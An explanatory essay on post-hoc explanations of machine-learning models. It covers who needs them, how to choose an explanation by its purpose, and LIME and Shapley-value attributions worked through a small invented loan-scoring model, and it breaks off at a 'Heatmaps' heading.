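# Post-hoc explanations of AI models for designers and end users

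## What a post-hoc explanation is and who asks for one

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. It may be a list of the inputs that most influenced an output, a coloured overlay on an X-ray, or a sentence telling a loan applicant what would have led to a different answer. The field of explainable AI (XAI) includes both the methods for producing these explanations and models simple enough not to need them. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a specification from two international standards bodies, defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. Explainability therefore depends on the audience, and an explanation that satisfies the engineer who built a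 model may not help a loan applicant understand its decision.

### Why a trained model is hard to account for

A trained model is a formula whose numbers come from data. Suppose a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan. An engineer gathers records of past loans, each with a known outcome and a set of features, which are inputs such as income or debt. A program then adjusts the formula's numbers, called parameters, until its outputs closely fit the known outcomes. The bank can then enter a new applicant's features and get a score. No one writes down a rule for who should get a loan, so any rule is contained in the parameters.

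This causes no difficulty when a model has only a handful of parameters. A deep neural network, the kind of model behind image recognition and chatbots, passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Someone with the model file could print them all and still not understand how the model works. According to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators, nobody can conclusively trace an output back to particular inputs because there are so many parameters and they interact non-linearly, so the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. Language models also choose each next word at random from likely candidates, so the same question can get a different answer the second time.

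Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, distinguish training opacity, where an expert can't say how the training data led to such a model's parameters, from inference opacity, where an expert can't say why a particular input leads to a particular output. Post-hoc explanations mostly address inference opacity. Some models are hard to explain only because their owners keep them secret. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it.

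### A loan model that anyone can read

The following model is invented and deliberately small. It has three features, with money in thousands of euros:

The score starts at 30, adds income, and subtracts debt and 10 points for each late payment. It subtracts another 10 points if debt is above 20 and there is at least one late payment.

The bank approves any application that scores 50 or more. A refused applicant and a reference case will recur as examples. The reference case, which researchers often call the baseline, is the input against which a method measures each feature's contribution.

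| | Applicant | Reference case |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 30 | 30 |
| Income | 35, so +35 | 40, so +40 |
| Debt | 25, so −25 | 10, so −10 |
| Late payments | 1, so −10 | none |
| Further penalty | −10 | none |
| Score | 20 (refused) | 60 (approved) |

The two cases differ by 40 points. Lower income accounts for 5 of them, higher debt for 15 and the late payment for 10. The remaining 10 come from the further penalty, which applies only when high debt and a late payment occur together. Removing either one restores all 10 points, so the arithmetic alone does not determine how to divide them between debt and lateness. A method that gives every feature its own score still has to divide them.

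The model is deliberately simple enough that a reader can work out by hand why the bank refused this applicant. The reader can then apply an explanation method as if the formula were hidden, and compare the method's explanation with the true reason. Real neural networks don't come with a known correct explanation to compare against.

### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

The loan model's formula is its explanation, and models of this kind are readable by design. Rudin describes another, which predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On records from Broward County, Florida, these three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

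Rudin argues that people should use models like this one for high-stakes decisions. Her reason is that a post-hoc explanation cannot match an opaque model everywhere, since it could then replace the model, and readers cannot tell where the explanation is wrong. She adds that when data come as tables of meaningful features, the supposed loss of accuracy from using such models is largely a myth, and that she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a fully opaque model.

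Recent evidence from tables of data supports her view. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate readable curve for each feature, with nine alternatives. In one of the main comparisons, the readable model scored 0.8430 on the study's measure of predictive performance, against 0.8440 for TabICL, a large pretrained model for tables. It took a tenth of a second to make predictions for 88,413 survey respondents, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

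Language is a harder case. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, a language model that passes its predictions through a layer of human-readable concepts drawn from a library of more than 33,000. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models, each trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing. But it is less readable than the loan formula, because everything before the concept layer is an ordinary network and part of each prediction still bypasses the labelled concepts, though that part shrinks as the models grow.

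Organisations often choose opaque models. Liao and Varshney (2021) point out in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* that such models may perform better on the dataset at hand, take less human effort to prepare, or come ready-made. Any explanation of these models has to come afterwards.

Hatherley and colleagues think an imperfect explanation is worth having. They observe that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and that people rely on those experts anyway. A doctor who can predict how a model's output will change when a patient's data change understands something useful about the model, even if she learned it from an approximate explanation. The comparison with human experts is weaker in the case of a refused loan applicant, who needs to know what actually counted against the application and gains little from an explanation that is merely plausible.

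Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies best to an explanation that stands in for the whole model. An explanation of a single output can be exactly true without replacing the model. For example, it is true that the applicant above would have scored 50 and got the loan with a debt of 5 instead of 25, but nobody could rebuild the formula from that statement. Whether a method produces true statements like this has to be checked for each method and model.

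### What an explanation covers, and what the method needs to see

A local explanation accounts for one output, such as why a particular applicant scored 20. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for example by stating that debts above 20 count extra against anyone who has paid late. Engineers can explain an opaque model globally by training a simple model to imitate it, or by plotting how its average output changes as one feature varies.

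Global summaries can mislead about individuals. Suppose one applicant in five has a late payment. A plot of average score against debt would then show an extra drop of 2 points just past a debt of 20, even though applicants with a late payment lose an extra 10 points there and the others lose none.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say global explanations are mainly for developers, validators and regulators, and local ones for customers. This division is a reasonable first guess, but the same person can need both. In Liao and Varshney's example, a doctor who starts using a risk-prediction tool first wants an overview of the system and later, when seeing a patient, wants the reasons for that patient's score.

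Methods also differ in what they need to see. Some need access to the model's internals. Gradient-based methods, for instance, work back through a network's layers to calculate how sharply the output would change if each input changed slightly, and they underlie many heatmaps, the overlays that mark influential regions of an image or words of a text. Other methods need only the ability to submit inputs and record outputs. They alter an applicant's income or debt, see what happens to the score, and build the explanation from the pattern; LIME and the search for counterfactual explanations both work this way. (A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change, like the remark about a debt of 5.)

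A bank that licenses its model from a supplier may have a contract that only lets it submit inputs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by British financial regulators in which half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) roughly match methods to readers. They suggest that techniques that trace a network's internal workings suit developers, while counterfactuals, which need no internal access, suit people who act on a model's outputs or are affected by them. Their design proposal leaves open whether these readers do better with the method assigned to them.

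### Four groups who ask

A stakeholder is anyone who builds with a model, uses it, oversees it or is affected by it. Stakeholders include auditors and regulators, but most research on how people receive explanations has focused on four other groups.

Engineers want explanations so they can repair and improve the model. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations. The data scientists among them wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, which features they could drop, and whether the data had drifted since training. For the loan model, an engineer might want to know whether the further penalty reflects real defaults or a chance pattern in the records.

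Designers plan what people see and do when they use a product. Neither Liao and Varshney's list of groups who need explanations nor the one by Dhar and colleagues includes them, which is odd, since designers often decide what everyone else sees. In *Designerly Understanding*, Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues (2023) gave 23 practitioners a ready-made text summariser and asked them to design a feature to stop people from sharing articles they had misunderstood. The designers wanted to understand the model so that they could discard risky ideas, adapt the design to situations where the model performs differently, explain the model to users, and argue for users' interests with colleagues. A designer might ask, "For whom will this fail, and what should the screen show when it does?"

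Doctors, loan officers and job counsellors are among the people who make decisions with AI advice. They usually know their field well but know very little about the technology. The loan officer who sees a score of 20 asks, "Why is this applicant's score so low, and should I go along with it?" The officer may also know things that the model does not use, such as that the applicant starts a new job next month, and needs some idea of what the score already covers to weigh these facts.

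The person affected by a decision has the most at stake and generally the least information. The expected question is "What would have to change for me to get the loan?" Liao and Varshney include it in a bank of more than fifty user questions, which Liao and other colleagues compiled by interviewing twenty designers. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let people without technical training ask whatever they liked, and the range was wider. The 24 participants, among them job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers, each considered either an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances or a health-monitoring wristband. They asked about the intention behind the system, who was responsible for it, how someone could misuse it, and whether deploying it was right. None of the questions in the researchers' categories of system context and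 system usage had been in the earlier bank. The set-up encouraged such questions, because participants were voting on whether to adopt a system and nobody had just been turned down by one, but a list of influential features still answers none of them.

Bhatt and colleagues found in interviews that machine-learning engineers were the most common readers of explanations, and that organisations held explanations back from end users, the people without engineering training who use a model's output or are subject to it. Explanations often clashed with what experts in the field believed, some took too long to compute, and some risked exposing private data. The interviews are seven years old, but *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers and product owners at news organisations, still cites them for the finding that engineers use explanations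 mainly for debugging and model development. It also cites research in which data scientists, despite their technical training, over-trusted and misused the tools.

Researchers have seldom tested how well explanations work for other readers. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They could identify 128 (0.7%) that had tested an explanation on people. They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation", so they must have missed studies that used other wording. Even if they missed nine out of ten of the papers that tested explanations on people, the share would be only 7%.

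Bhatt and colleagues also found that the organisations they spoke to had no settled way of deciding why they wanted an explanation. Better techniques would not remove this difficulty, and until somebody decides what the explanation is for, there is little basis for choosing one method over another.

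## Deciding what the explanation is for

People want to understand a model so that they can do something, such as repair it, rely on it or appeal against its output. These purposes require different information. An engineer checking the further penalty in the loan model needs to see how thousands of scores behave, while the refused applicant needs to know only about their own. So whoever explains a model should start with a purpose, then choose and judge the explanation by whether it serves that purpose.

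Hardly anyone would dispute the first two steps, but the conclusion rules out the common practice of picking a well-known technique, running it and showing people the output. It also means that nobody can call an explanation good without saying what it is good for.

### Working backwards from the goal

The philosopher Buchholz (2022) develops the argument in detail in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. He borrows from the theory of knowledge the principle that someone with a given end ought to adopt certain means if and only if those means further that end. He then refines the task of explainable AI from providing instruments for explaining machine-learning methods to providing instruments for explaining a topic *t* to a stakeholder *s* in order to achieve a goal *g*. The instrument is the explanation method, such as LIME, and the topic is the aspect of the model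 that needs explaining.

A method can fail in two ways. The instrument may not produce an explanation of that topic that suits that stakeholder, or the explanation may not achieve the goal. Buchholz says to choose a method by working backwards from the goal to the explanation that would achieve it, and then to the instruments that could produce that explanation. A more exact description of the topic, the stakeholder and the goal leaves fewer instruments to choose from, though usually more than one. Someone has to write that description before choosing a method. Buchholz complains that the European Union's data protection regulation and its draft AI Act required transparency without specifying what people should understand.

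Buchholz's discussion of counterfactual explanations shows how the second link can fail. He accepts them for spotting and contesting a bad decision, but not for telling people how to get a better one, because they ignore cause and effect in the world outside the model. Suppose the loan applicant learns that a debt of 5 would have been low enough, sells her car to pay off the other 20, and so loses an evening job that brought in 5. Her income is now 30, her score is 45, and the bank refuses her again. The explanation was correct about the model but was bad advice for her. Buchholz's rejection seems too broad, though, since the same explanation would be good advice for an applicant who could pay off the debt from savings.

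### Who is asking, and what they already know

The stakeholder is one of four entries in Buchholz's scheme, and Zednik (2019) makes it central in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. He starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not then know everything relevant to explaining it, so no model is opaque in itself. Zednik's main example is also a loan system. The teller who types in an application has to know what kind of value goes in each field and which output to pass on, while the engineer who maintains the system needs to know about the parameters or internal representations that turn inputs into outputs. Zednik adapts a scheme from cognitive science to sort questions into what a program does, why, how and where, and matches them to people's roles.

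Buchholz replies that a person's role does not determine which explanation they need. An applicant interested in machine learning might ask both why the bank refused her and how the system works internally, and she needs a different explanation for each.

Describing people by role can also hide what they know. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) points out that a label like "consumer" covers both doctors and patients, and that a scale from novice to expert ignores what people learn from experience. The paper separates three kinds of knowledge: formal knowledge from textbooks, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from lived experience. Each can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider setting, such as a history of discrimination in lending. The loan applicant may know nothing about machine learning and still know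 that her payment was late because the bank mishandled a transfer. Leaving the late payment out of the explanation because she is a novice would keep her from using the most useful thing she knows.

Suresh and colleagues also split needs into long-term goals, the objectives that serve them and immediate tasks. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) gives examples from their scheme, with seeing how features influence an output as a task, debugging as an objective and trust as a goal. A team can complete the task without getting closer to the goal.

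Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want from Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, use the word "desiderata" for everything stakeholders want from a system. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists their stakeholders as users, developers, affected parties, regulators and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use). According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review for the construction industry, Langer and colleagues give each desideratum two sides. For example, the applicant wants the loan model to be fair and also wants to be able to tell whether it is. An explanation can help directly only with the second. If the model penalises people for the bank's own mistakes, a perfect explanation will reveal this, but somebody still has to remove the penalty.

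### The aim behind the aim

In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning’s Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge thinks that Buchholz and others mostly describe proximate aims, which are to make some aspect of a model understandable to somebody. The ultimate aim is whatever that understanding is for, and it may have nothing to do with explanation.

One of Boge's examples comes from a conference where the audience had to choose a surgeon for a cancer operation. The human surgeon's patients had a 15% chance of dying and the robot's had 2%, but nobody knew how the robot worked and no one could ask. All but one person chose the human. Boge concludes that in medicine the ultimate aim of explaining is to get patients to consent to the most reliable method, or simply to save lives. In his other example, a hiring system ranks a Black woman last. If an explanation shows a manager that her race and sex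 influenced the ranking, and he rejects her anyway, he can be held responsible, so the ultimate aim here is to establish who is responsible for the decision. In science, it is to understand the phenomenon being studied. Boge infers that ultimate aims vary with the setting in which people use a model, rather than from person to person.

In the surgery example, if the aim is to get patients to accept the robot, a reassuring but false explanation might work as well as the truth. Boge can avoid this problem because he speaks of consent, and agreement based on a false explanation is hardly consent. But a false explanation can achieve many other stated goals, such as "increase trust" and "improve adoption". Before adopting a goal, a team should therefore check whether a false explanation would achieve it just as well. If it would, the team should reword the goal, for instance from "users trust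 the score" to "users accept the score when it is right and question it when it is wrong".

### A person, a question and an action

Before a product team looks at any method, it can name the person who needs the explanation, write down the question in that person's own words, and name the action that the answer should make possible. Teams most easily forget the action. In *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), a designer of a supply-chain tool explained why the action matters. When the tool predicts a late delivery, users need to know the reason because it determines what they do next. They can do nothing about the weather, but a quick phone call may fix a smaller problem.

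Liao, Gruen and Miller built the question bank mentioned earlier to help with the second entry. They first sorted the questions that existing algorithms could answer into nine categories. Three cover the model's data, output and performance, and one covers how it works overall. The other five concern single cases: why this output, why not another, what if something changed, what would produce a different output, and what could change without altering it. They then showed the categories on virtual cards to the 20 designers, all from IBM, and asked which questions users raised. The interviews yielded 170 questions, 46 of which fitted none of the categories. After setting aside those specific to one product, the researchers added new forms of question to the bank, such as how the system changes over time and what a term means.

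The difference between why and what-if questions matters in practice. A designer of an inventory tool found that LIME would give a garment's boot cut as the reason it would not sell, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would sell better.

These were designers' reports of what users ask, all from one company. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) describe a four-step process that starts with users themselves: collect their questions and their reasons for asking; group and rank the questions; work with engineers to match the top groups to methods; then create a design, test it against the users' reasons and revise it. They tried the process with a team building a system to predict which patients were at risk of events such as unplanned hospital admission. Nine doctors and research nurses produced 54 questions. All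 nine asked why a patient was at risk, six asked how to lower the risk, five asked about the training data and four asked about performance.

The IBM designers had predicted something different, ranking performance near the bottom and recalling only three what-if or how-to-change questions between them. A sample of nine clinicians and one product is too small to show what users in general ask, but the mismatch is a good reason not to rely on designers' memories.

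The last step of the process revealed a serious mistake. To answer the question about lowering risk, the team used an algorithm that finds the features whose change would most alter the prediction. The first design listed past emergency visits and a mood disorder among the "risk factors to eliminate". This answered the question as worded but was useless for deciding on a patient's care. The engineers barred the algorithm from proposing features that nobody can change, and the team linked the rest to resources such as a pneumonia vaccine order. The company kept the final system confidential, so the published account stops at this prototype and contains no evidence that clinicians made better decisions.

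Applied to the loan model, the procedure gives four entries for three people, because the applicant might do either of two things.

| Person | Question | Action | What the answer must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Who will find a refusal baffling? | Decide which refusals go to a human reviewer | How scores behave on either side of a debt of 20 |
| Loan officer | Does the score reflect what I know? | Uphold or override the refusal | The values used, and the score with other values |
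| Applicant who contests | What counted against me, and is it true? | Have a record corrected | Every recorded input that lowered the score |
| Applicant who reapplies | What would get me the loan? | Decide what to change, and when | A change within her reach that leads to 50 |

The designer needs to look at many applicants. Someone with an income of 50, one late payment and a debt of 20 scores exactly 50 and gets the loan. With a debt of 21, the score falls to 39. No explanation of the original applicant's score would show this drop, and people just past it are the most likely to be baffled by a refusal.

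The officer knows that the applicant is about to start a new job, which will raise her income to 45. That change alone raises the score from 20 to 30. If the late payment was the bank's mistake, correcting only that raises the score to 40. With both changes she scores 50, and the refusal should not stand. The officer could not learn this from a ranked list of what contributed to the original score of 20, and has to be able to enter other values and see the result.

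Correcting the record will not by itself get the applicant the loan, but it means that at her present income she has to reduce her debt only to 15 instead of 5. A letter that gives her only the figure of 5 steers her towards paying off 20, when she might have disputed one entry and paid off 10.

### How researchers choose in practice

Few researchers appear to work this way. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue in *Position* (July 2026) that the field has worked backwards, developing methods before it had clear objectives. They had a language model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. In 77% of the papers, the main contribution was a new method. Only 11% included a user study, and 11% formally defined explainability.

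The percentages are approximate, since the researchers agreed with the language model on 88% of the 25 questions they answered by hand. Only about a quarter of the papers were mainly about post-hoc explanation, while about half concerned models that are readable by design. The sample did not include conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Most of the papers did have a use in mind, as 76% claimed to show some concrete benefit, such as finding a bug, but most of them did not test it with the people meant to benefit.

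Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods. Eighteen had chosen their method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because it was backed by rigorous research. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 15 had trouble explaining the results to end users. Twenty named greater trust as a goal, which a false explanation can also achieve.

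Still, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who liked explanations may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found that practitioners were enthusiastic about tools they misunderstood. About 71% of the respondents were academics, so the survey provides little evidence about banks or hospitals.

### Objections

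People may not know what they need. In the hospital project, one clinician with long experience of AI came up with 12 questions, while another participant came up with three. Liao, Pribić and colleagues suggest using the question bank as a checklist, or showing people a scenario or a rough prototype. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* reports a related suggestion to ask people what they want to achieve instead of discussing techniques with them. These approaches help people who recognise a need once they see it. They don't help an applicant who doesn't know that the bank has recorded a late payment, since she won't ask whether the record is right. The checklist also has gaps because it was based on what algorithms could already answer. The laypeople whom Schmude and colleagues studied asked who was responsible for a system and whether anyone should deploy it. When the affected person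 cannot suspect a need, someone else, such as an auditor, has to ask, or the bank has to disclose what it holds without being asked.

A harder problem is that Buchholz's formula includes a goal but does not specify whose goal it should be. Suppose the bank wants fewer appeals. It could tell the applicant, truthfully, that a debt of 5 would have got her the loan, and leave out the late payment, which she could dispute. This explanation would serve the bank's goal very well. Milder conflicts are routine. The IBM designers, for example, had to weigh explanations against protecting proprietary data and avoiding legal trouble. Dhar and colleagues write that explaining a system involves deciding who gets to understand it.

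One reply, in the spirit of Langer and colleagues, is to list what every stakeholder wants, which would at least reveal what the bank wants. Boge could add that the setting has an ultimate aim, to make someone answerable for the refusal, and that hiding the late payment defeats it. But the bank and the applicant are in the same setting and disagree about what the explanation is for, which also counts against Boge's claim that aims depend on the setting rather than the person. Neither reply establishes whose goal should take priority, and the means-end principle can't either, because it starts from an end that somebody already has. The ranking has to come from ethics or the law, and in some places the law gives the affected person a right to an explanation.

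We can also owe someone an explanation that will improve no decision. If the refused applicant were about to emigrate and would never deal with the bank again, many people would say that she is still entitled to know why. A defender of the argument can call respect a goal like any other, and Buchholz does allow understanding to be a goal in its own right. This reply saves the claim that explanations serve goals but weakens it, because the claim becomes trivial if every motive for explaining counts as a goal. The reply also leaves open how to judge such an explanation, since an experiment that measures decisions would find no benefit.

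Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people can trust a model whose use is justified even if nobody can explain it. They would say that justification is what matters here. The bank explains the score if it tells the applicant that, given her high debt, her late payment took 20 points off. To justify the score, the bank would have to show that borrowers with both problems default more often and that it is fair to refuse them for this reason. Respect may well require this justification, and an account of how the model reached its output does not supply it.

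The last objection is that researchers may need to develop methods before they can set clear goals. In deep learning, engineers found designs that worked and the theory came afterwards. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that anyone could see whether deep learning's predictions improved, while explainability has no comparable measure of progress. They do not ask researchers to stop developing methods. Their answer is convincing when a team wants to give explanations to end users. It is weaker for early research, because what people want depends partly on what they have seen a method do. When Liao, Gruen and Miller ran their interviews, few commercial products offered counterfactuals and users seldom asked for them, but several designers thought of uses once they saw the cards. The hospital team did not realize that its goal required changeable risk factors until an algorithm proposed eliminating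 a patient's medical history.

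## Scoring the inputs with LIME, SHAP and heatmaps

The applicant who contests her refusal needs to know what counted against her. The best-known explanation methods produce a feature attribution, a score for each feature that measures how much it contributed to one output. A bank might show these scores as a bar chart, and a radiology program might overlay them on an X-ray as a heatmap. A method has to define a contribution before it can measure one, and there are several reasonable definitions. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that all of them make assumptions and that the scores have no meaning apart from those assumptions.

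### LIME: a straight line near one case

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply close to one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on this idea. The method has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input. For a text, the program deletes random words. For a photograph, it greys out random patches. For a number such as debt, it can try other amounts.
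2. Submit each copy to the model and record the output.
3. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original. The weight is $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off.
4. Fit a simple linear model to the copies and their outputs, using at most $K$ features. Its coefficients are the scores.

The fit in the last step minimises the weighted squared error

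$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,$$

where $f$ is the model, $g$ is the linear stand-in and $\pi(z)$ is the weight of copy $z$.

Suppose a program varies only the applicant's debt, keeping her income at 35 and her late payments at one. If it tries debts of 21, 23, 25, 27 and 29, the scores are 24, 22, 20, 18 and 16. A straight line with a slope of −1 fits these scores perfectly, so each extra thousand euros of debt lowers the score by one point. If it tries 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 instead, the scores are 40, 35, 20, 15 and 10, and the best line has a slope of −1.6. The line is steeper because a 10-point penalty begins just above 20, and this wider range includes debts on both sides of that threshold. Giving the debts of 20 and 30 half weight, and those of 15 and 35 a quarter, changes the slope to about −1.7.

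The applicant needs 30 more points. With a slope of −1, she would have to cut her debt by 30, which is more than she owes. With a slope of −1.6, she would cut it by about 19, which would bring her to just under 49 points and another refusal. She actually needs to cut it by 20. The slope of −1 is correct for small changes, and −1.6 is a correct average over a range that includes the penalty, but a bar labelled "debt" does not show which range it covers.

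Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that used no more than ten features for any one output, so that they knew which features mattered. LIME found over 90% of them. It also showed that a model that sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist with 94% accuracy relied partly on an irrelevant word, "Posting". The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheist group.

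They also describe two limits. A model's output may curve so sharply, even close to the input, that no straight line fits. The pieces that the program switches on and off may also be the wrong ones. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, no list of patches can explain why. The program can at least measure how well the line fits and report this to the reader. With debts from 15 to 35, for instance, the unweighted line gives the applicant 24 points, while the model gives her 20. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the fitting itself adds uncertainty, because the copies are a random sample and a second run can produce different scores.

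### SHAP: sharing out a difference

In the loan model, 10 of the 40 points between the applicant and the reference case come from a joint penalty for debt and lateness. Game theory has a standard method for dividing such a joint effect, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for players who earn a payoff together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses this method as the basis of SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which treats the features as the players.

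Start with the reference case and switch its features to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how the score changes at each step. The change due to a feature may depend on which features have already switched, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. In symbols, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

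$F$ is the set of all features, and $S$ is any group of features that excludes $i$. In this simple version, $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The term in brackets is the change in output when $i$ also switches to the applicant's value. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 when $S$ has zero or two members and 1/6 when it has one.

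The loan model has eight groups to score:

| Features at the applicant's values | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the reference case) | 60 |
| Income | 55 |
| Debt | 45 |
| Late payment | 50 |
| Income and debt | 40 |
| Income and late payment | 45 |
| Debt and late payment | 25 |
| All three (the applicant) | 20 |

Switching debt costs 15 points if the late payment has not yet switched and 25 if it has. Its score is therefore

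$$\tfrac13(-15)+\tfrac16(-15)+\tfrac16(-25)+\tfrac13(-25)=-20.$$

The late payment likewise subtracts 10 or 20 points, for an average score of −15. Income subtracts 5 in every order. The three scores sum to −40, and debt and the late payment each account for half of their joint penalty.

Lundberg and Lee justify this division with three properties. The scores must sum to the gap between the output and the starting point. A feature that is missing from the input, meaning that it keeps its reference value, must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every group, its score must not fall. They show that, for a fixed $v$, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME with its usual weights can violate the first or the third.

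People also seem to find SHAP's way of dividing credit natural. Lundberg and Lee gave online workers two short puzzles about sharing credit, and the most common answers matched SHAP much better than competing methods. The studies were small, with 30 and 52 participants, and they tested whether people would divide credit this way but not what people would conclude from the scores.

### Two reference cases, two correct answers

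If the reference case instead has a debt of 25, the same as the applicant's, and nothing else changes, its score drops from 60 to 45. That leaves only 25 points to divide among the inputs. Income still gets −5. Debt gets 0 because it no longer differs. The late payment gets −20 because the reference case already has a high debt, so the late payment always triggers the penalty.

Both sets of scores are correct, because they are answers to different questions. Using the original reference case answers "Why did I score lower than someone with a small debt and a clean record?", while using the new one answers "Why did I score lower than someone who owes as much as I do?"

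The applicant would draw different conclusions from the two sets of scores. Scores of −5, −20 and −15 suggest that debt is her main problem. Scores of −5, 0 and −20 suggest that debt played no part, so she might dispute the late payment and leave her debt as it is. Winning the dispute would not get her the loan on its own.

She could also mistake a score for the number of points she would gain by changing that input. In the original list, the late payment gets −15, but correcting the record would gain her 20 points. Debt gets −20, but reducing it to 10 would gain her 25. The gains are larger because each score includes only half of the joint penalty, and either change would remove all of it.

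The choice of reference case can also hide an input's effect. If the reference case has one late payment and a debt of 10, the applicant's scores are −5 for income, −25 for debt and 0 for lateness. These scores are correct, but lateness, the entry she could dispute, no longer appears to matter. *RelShap* (2026) cites earlier research showing that manipulated or heavily skewed reference data can substantially distort SHAP's scores.

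Engineers usually average over a sample of past records instead of using a single reference case. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in the features that have not switched. Some use one fixed case, which takes little computation but makes the results very sensitive to the choice of case. Others draw from past records, or only from records to which the model gave a certain kind of output. The last option looks well suited to a refused applicant, because the bank could compare her only with people it approved.

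### Features that go together

Correlations between features create a problem for SHAP, because it has to estimate the model's output when only some features are known. For example, high earners tend to borrow more, and people with large debts may be more likely to pay late.

Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's average output among cases that share the applicant's values for the features in $S$. This is hard to estimate, so they suggest an approximation that treats features as independent and fills in the other values from anyone's record. The definition and the approximation can give quite different scores. Suppose the bank also records whether customers pay by standing order, which the formula does not use, and that every customer without a standing order has paid late once, while nobody else has. The applicant's lack of a standing order then reveals her late payment. Under the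 original definition, standing order and late payment must get equal scores, and the applicant would read that having no standing order counted against her. Under the approximation, standing order scores zero, which correctly reflects the formula.

The approximation creates impossible combinations of inputs. If the model also used the ratio of debt to income, the program might submit an income of 40 and a debt of 25 with a ratio calculated from an income of 35. The training data contained no such combination, and the model's output for it could be almost anything.

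Sarpong and Commey report that researchers have made opposite recommendations about which kind of score to use. The choice should depend on the purpose. The applicant asks what the bank's model used, so she should get scores that are zero for anything it did not use. An auditor who suspects that the model penalises a group through a stand-in feature might want scores that can be nonzero for unused features, because they reveal the association.

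### Shortcuts and their price

Three features form 8 groups, but 30 features form more than a billion. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose shortcut, tries a sample of the groups and fits a weighted linear model to the results. This is LIME with the weights chosen so that a fit to all the groups would give exact Shapley values. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP uses their structure to calculate the exact scores in a reasonable time.

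Sampling can change the explanation a person receives. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and the same refused applicant from a German credit dataset. In one run, the top three features were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another, they were savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. The model was highly confident about this refusal, so uncertainty in its output does not explain the difference.

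Much of the variation again comes from the reference case. Each run drew a new sample of 100 past records to fill in the missing features, so it compared the applicant with different records. The program also sampled the groups at random, and Hwang and colleagues could not fully separate the two causes. Larger samples reduce the variation but take longer to process. Explaining 9,000 cases once, with 100 records each, took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Condensing the records into a few typical ones made the scores steadier, but these scores could differ sharply from those based on the full data. A bank could fix the sample so that the same applicant always gets the same letter, but the sample might still be a poor one.

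### Heatmaps

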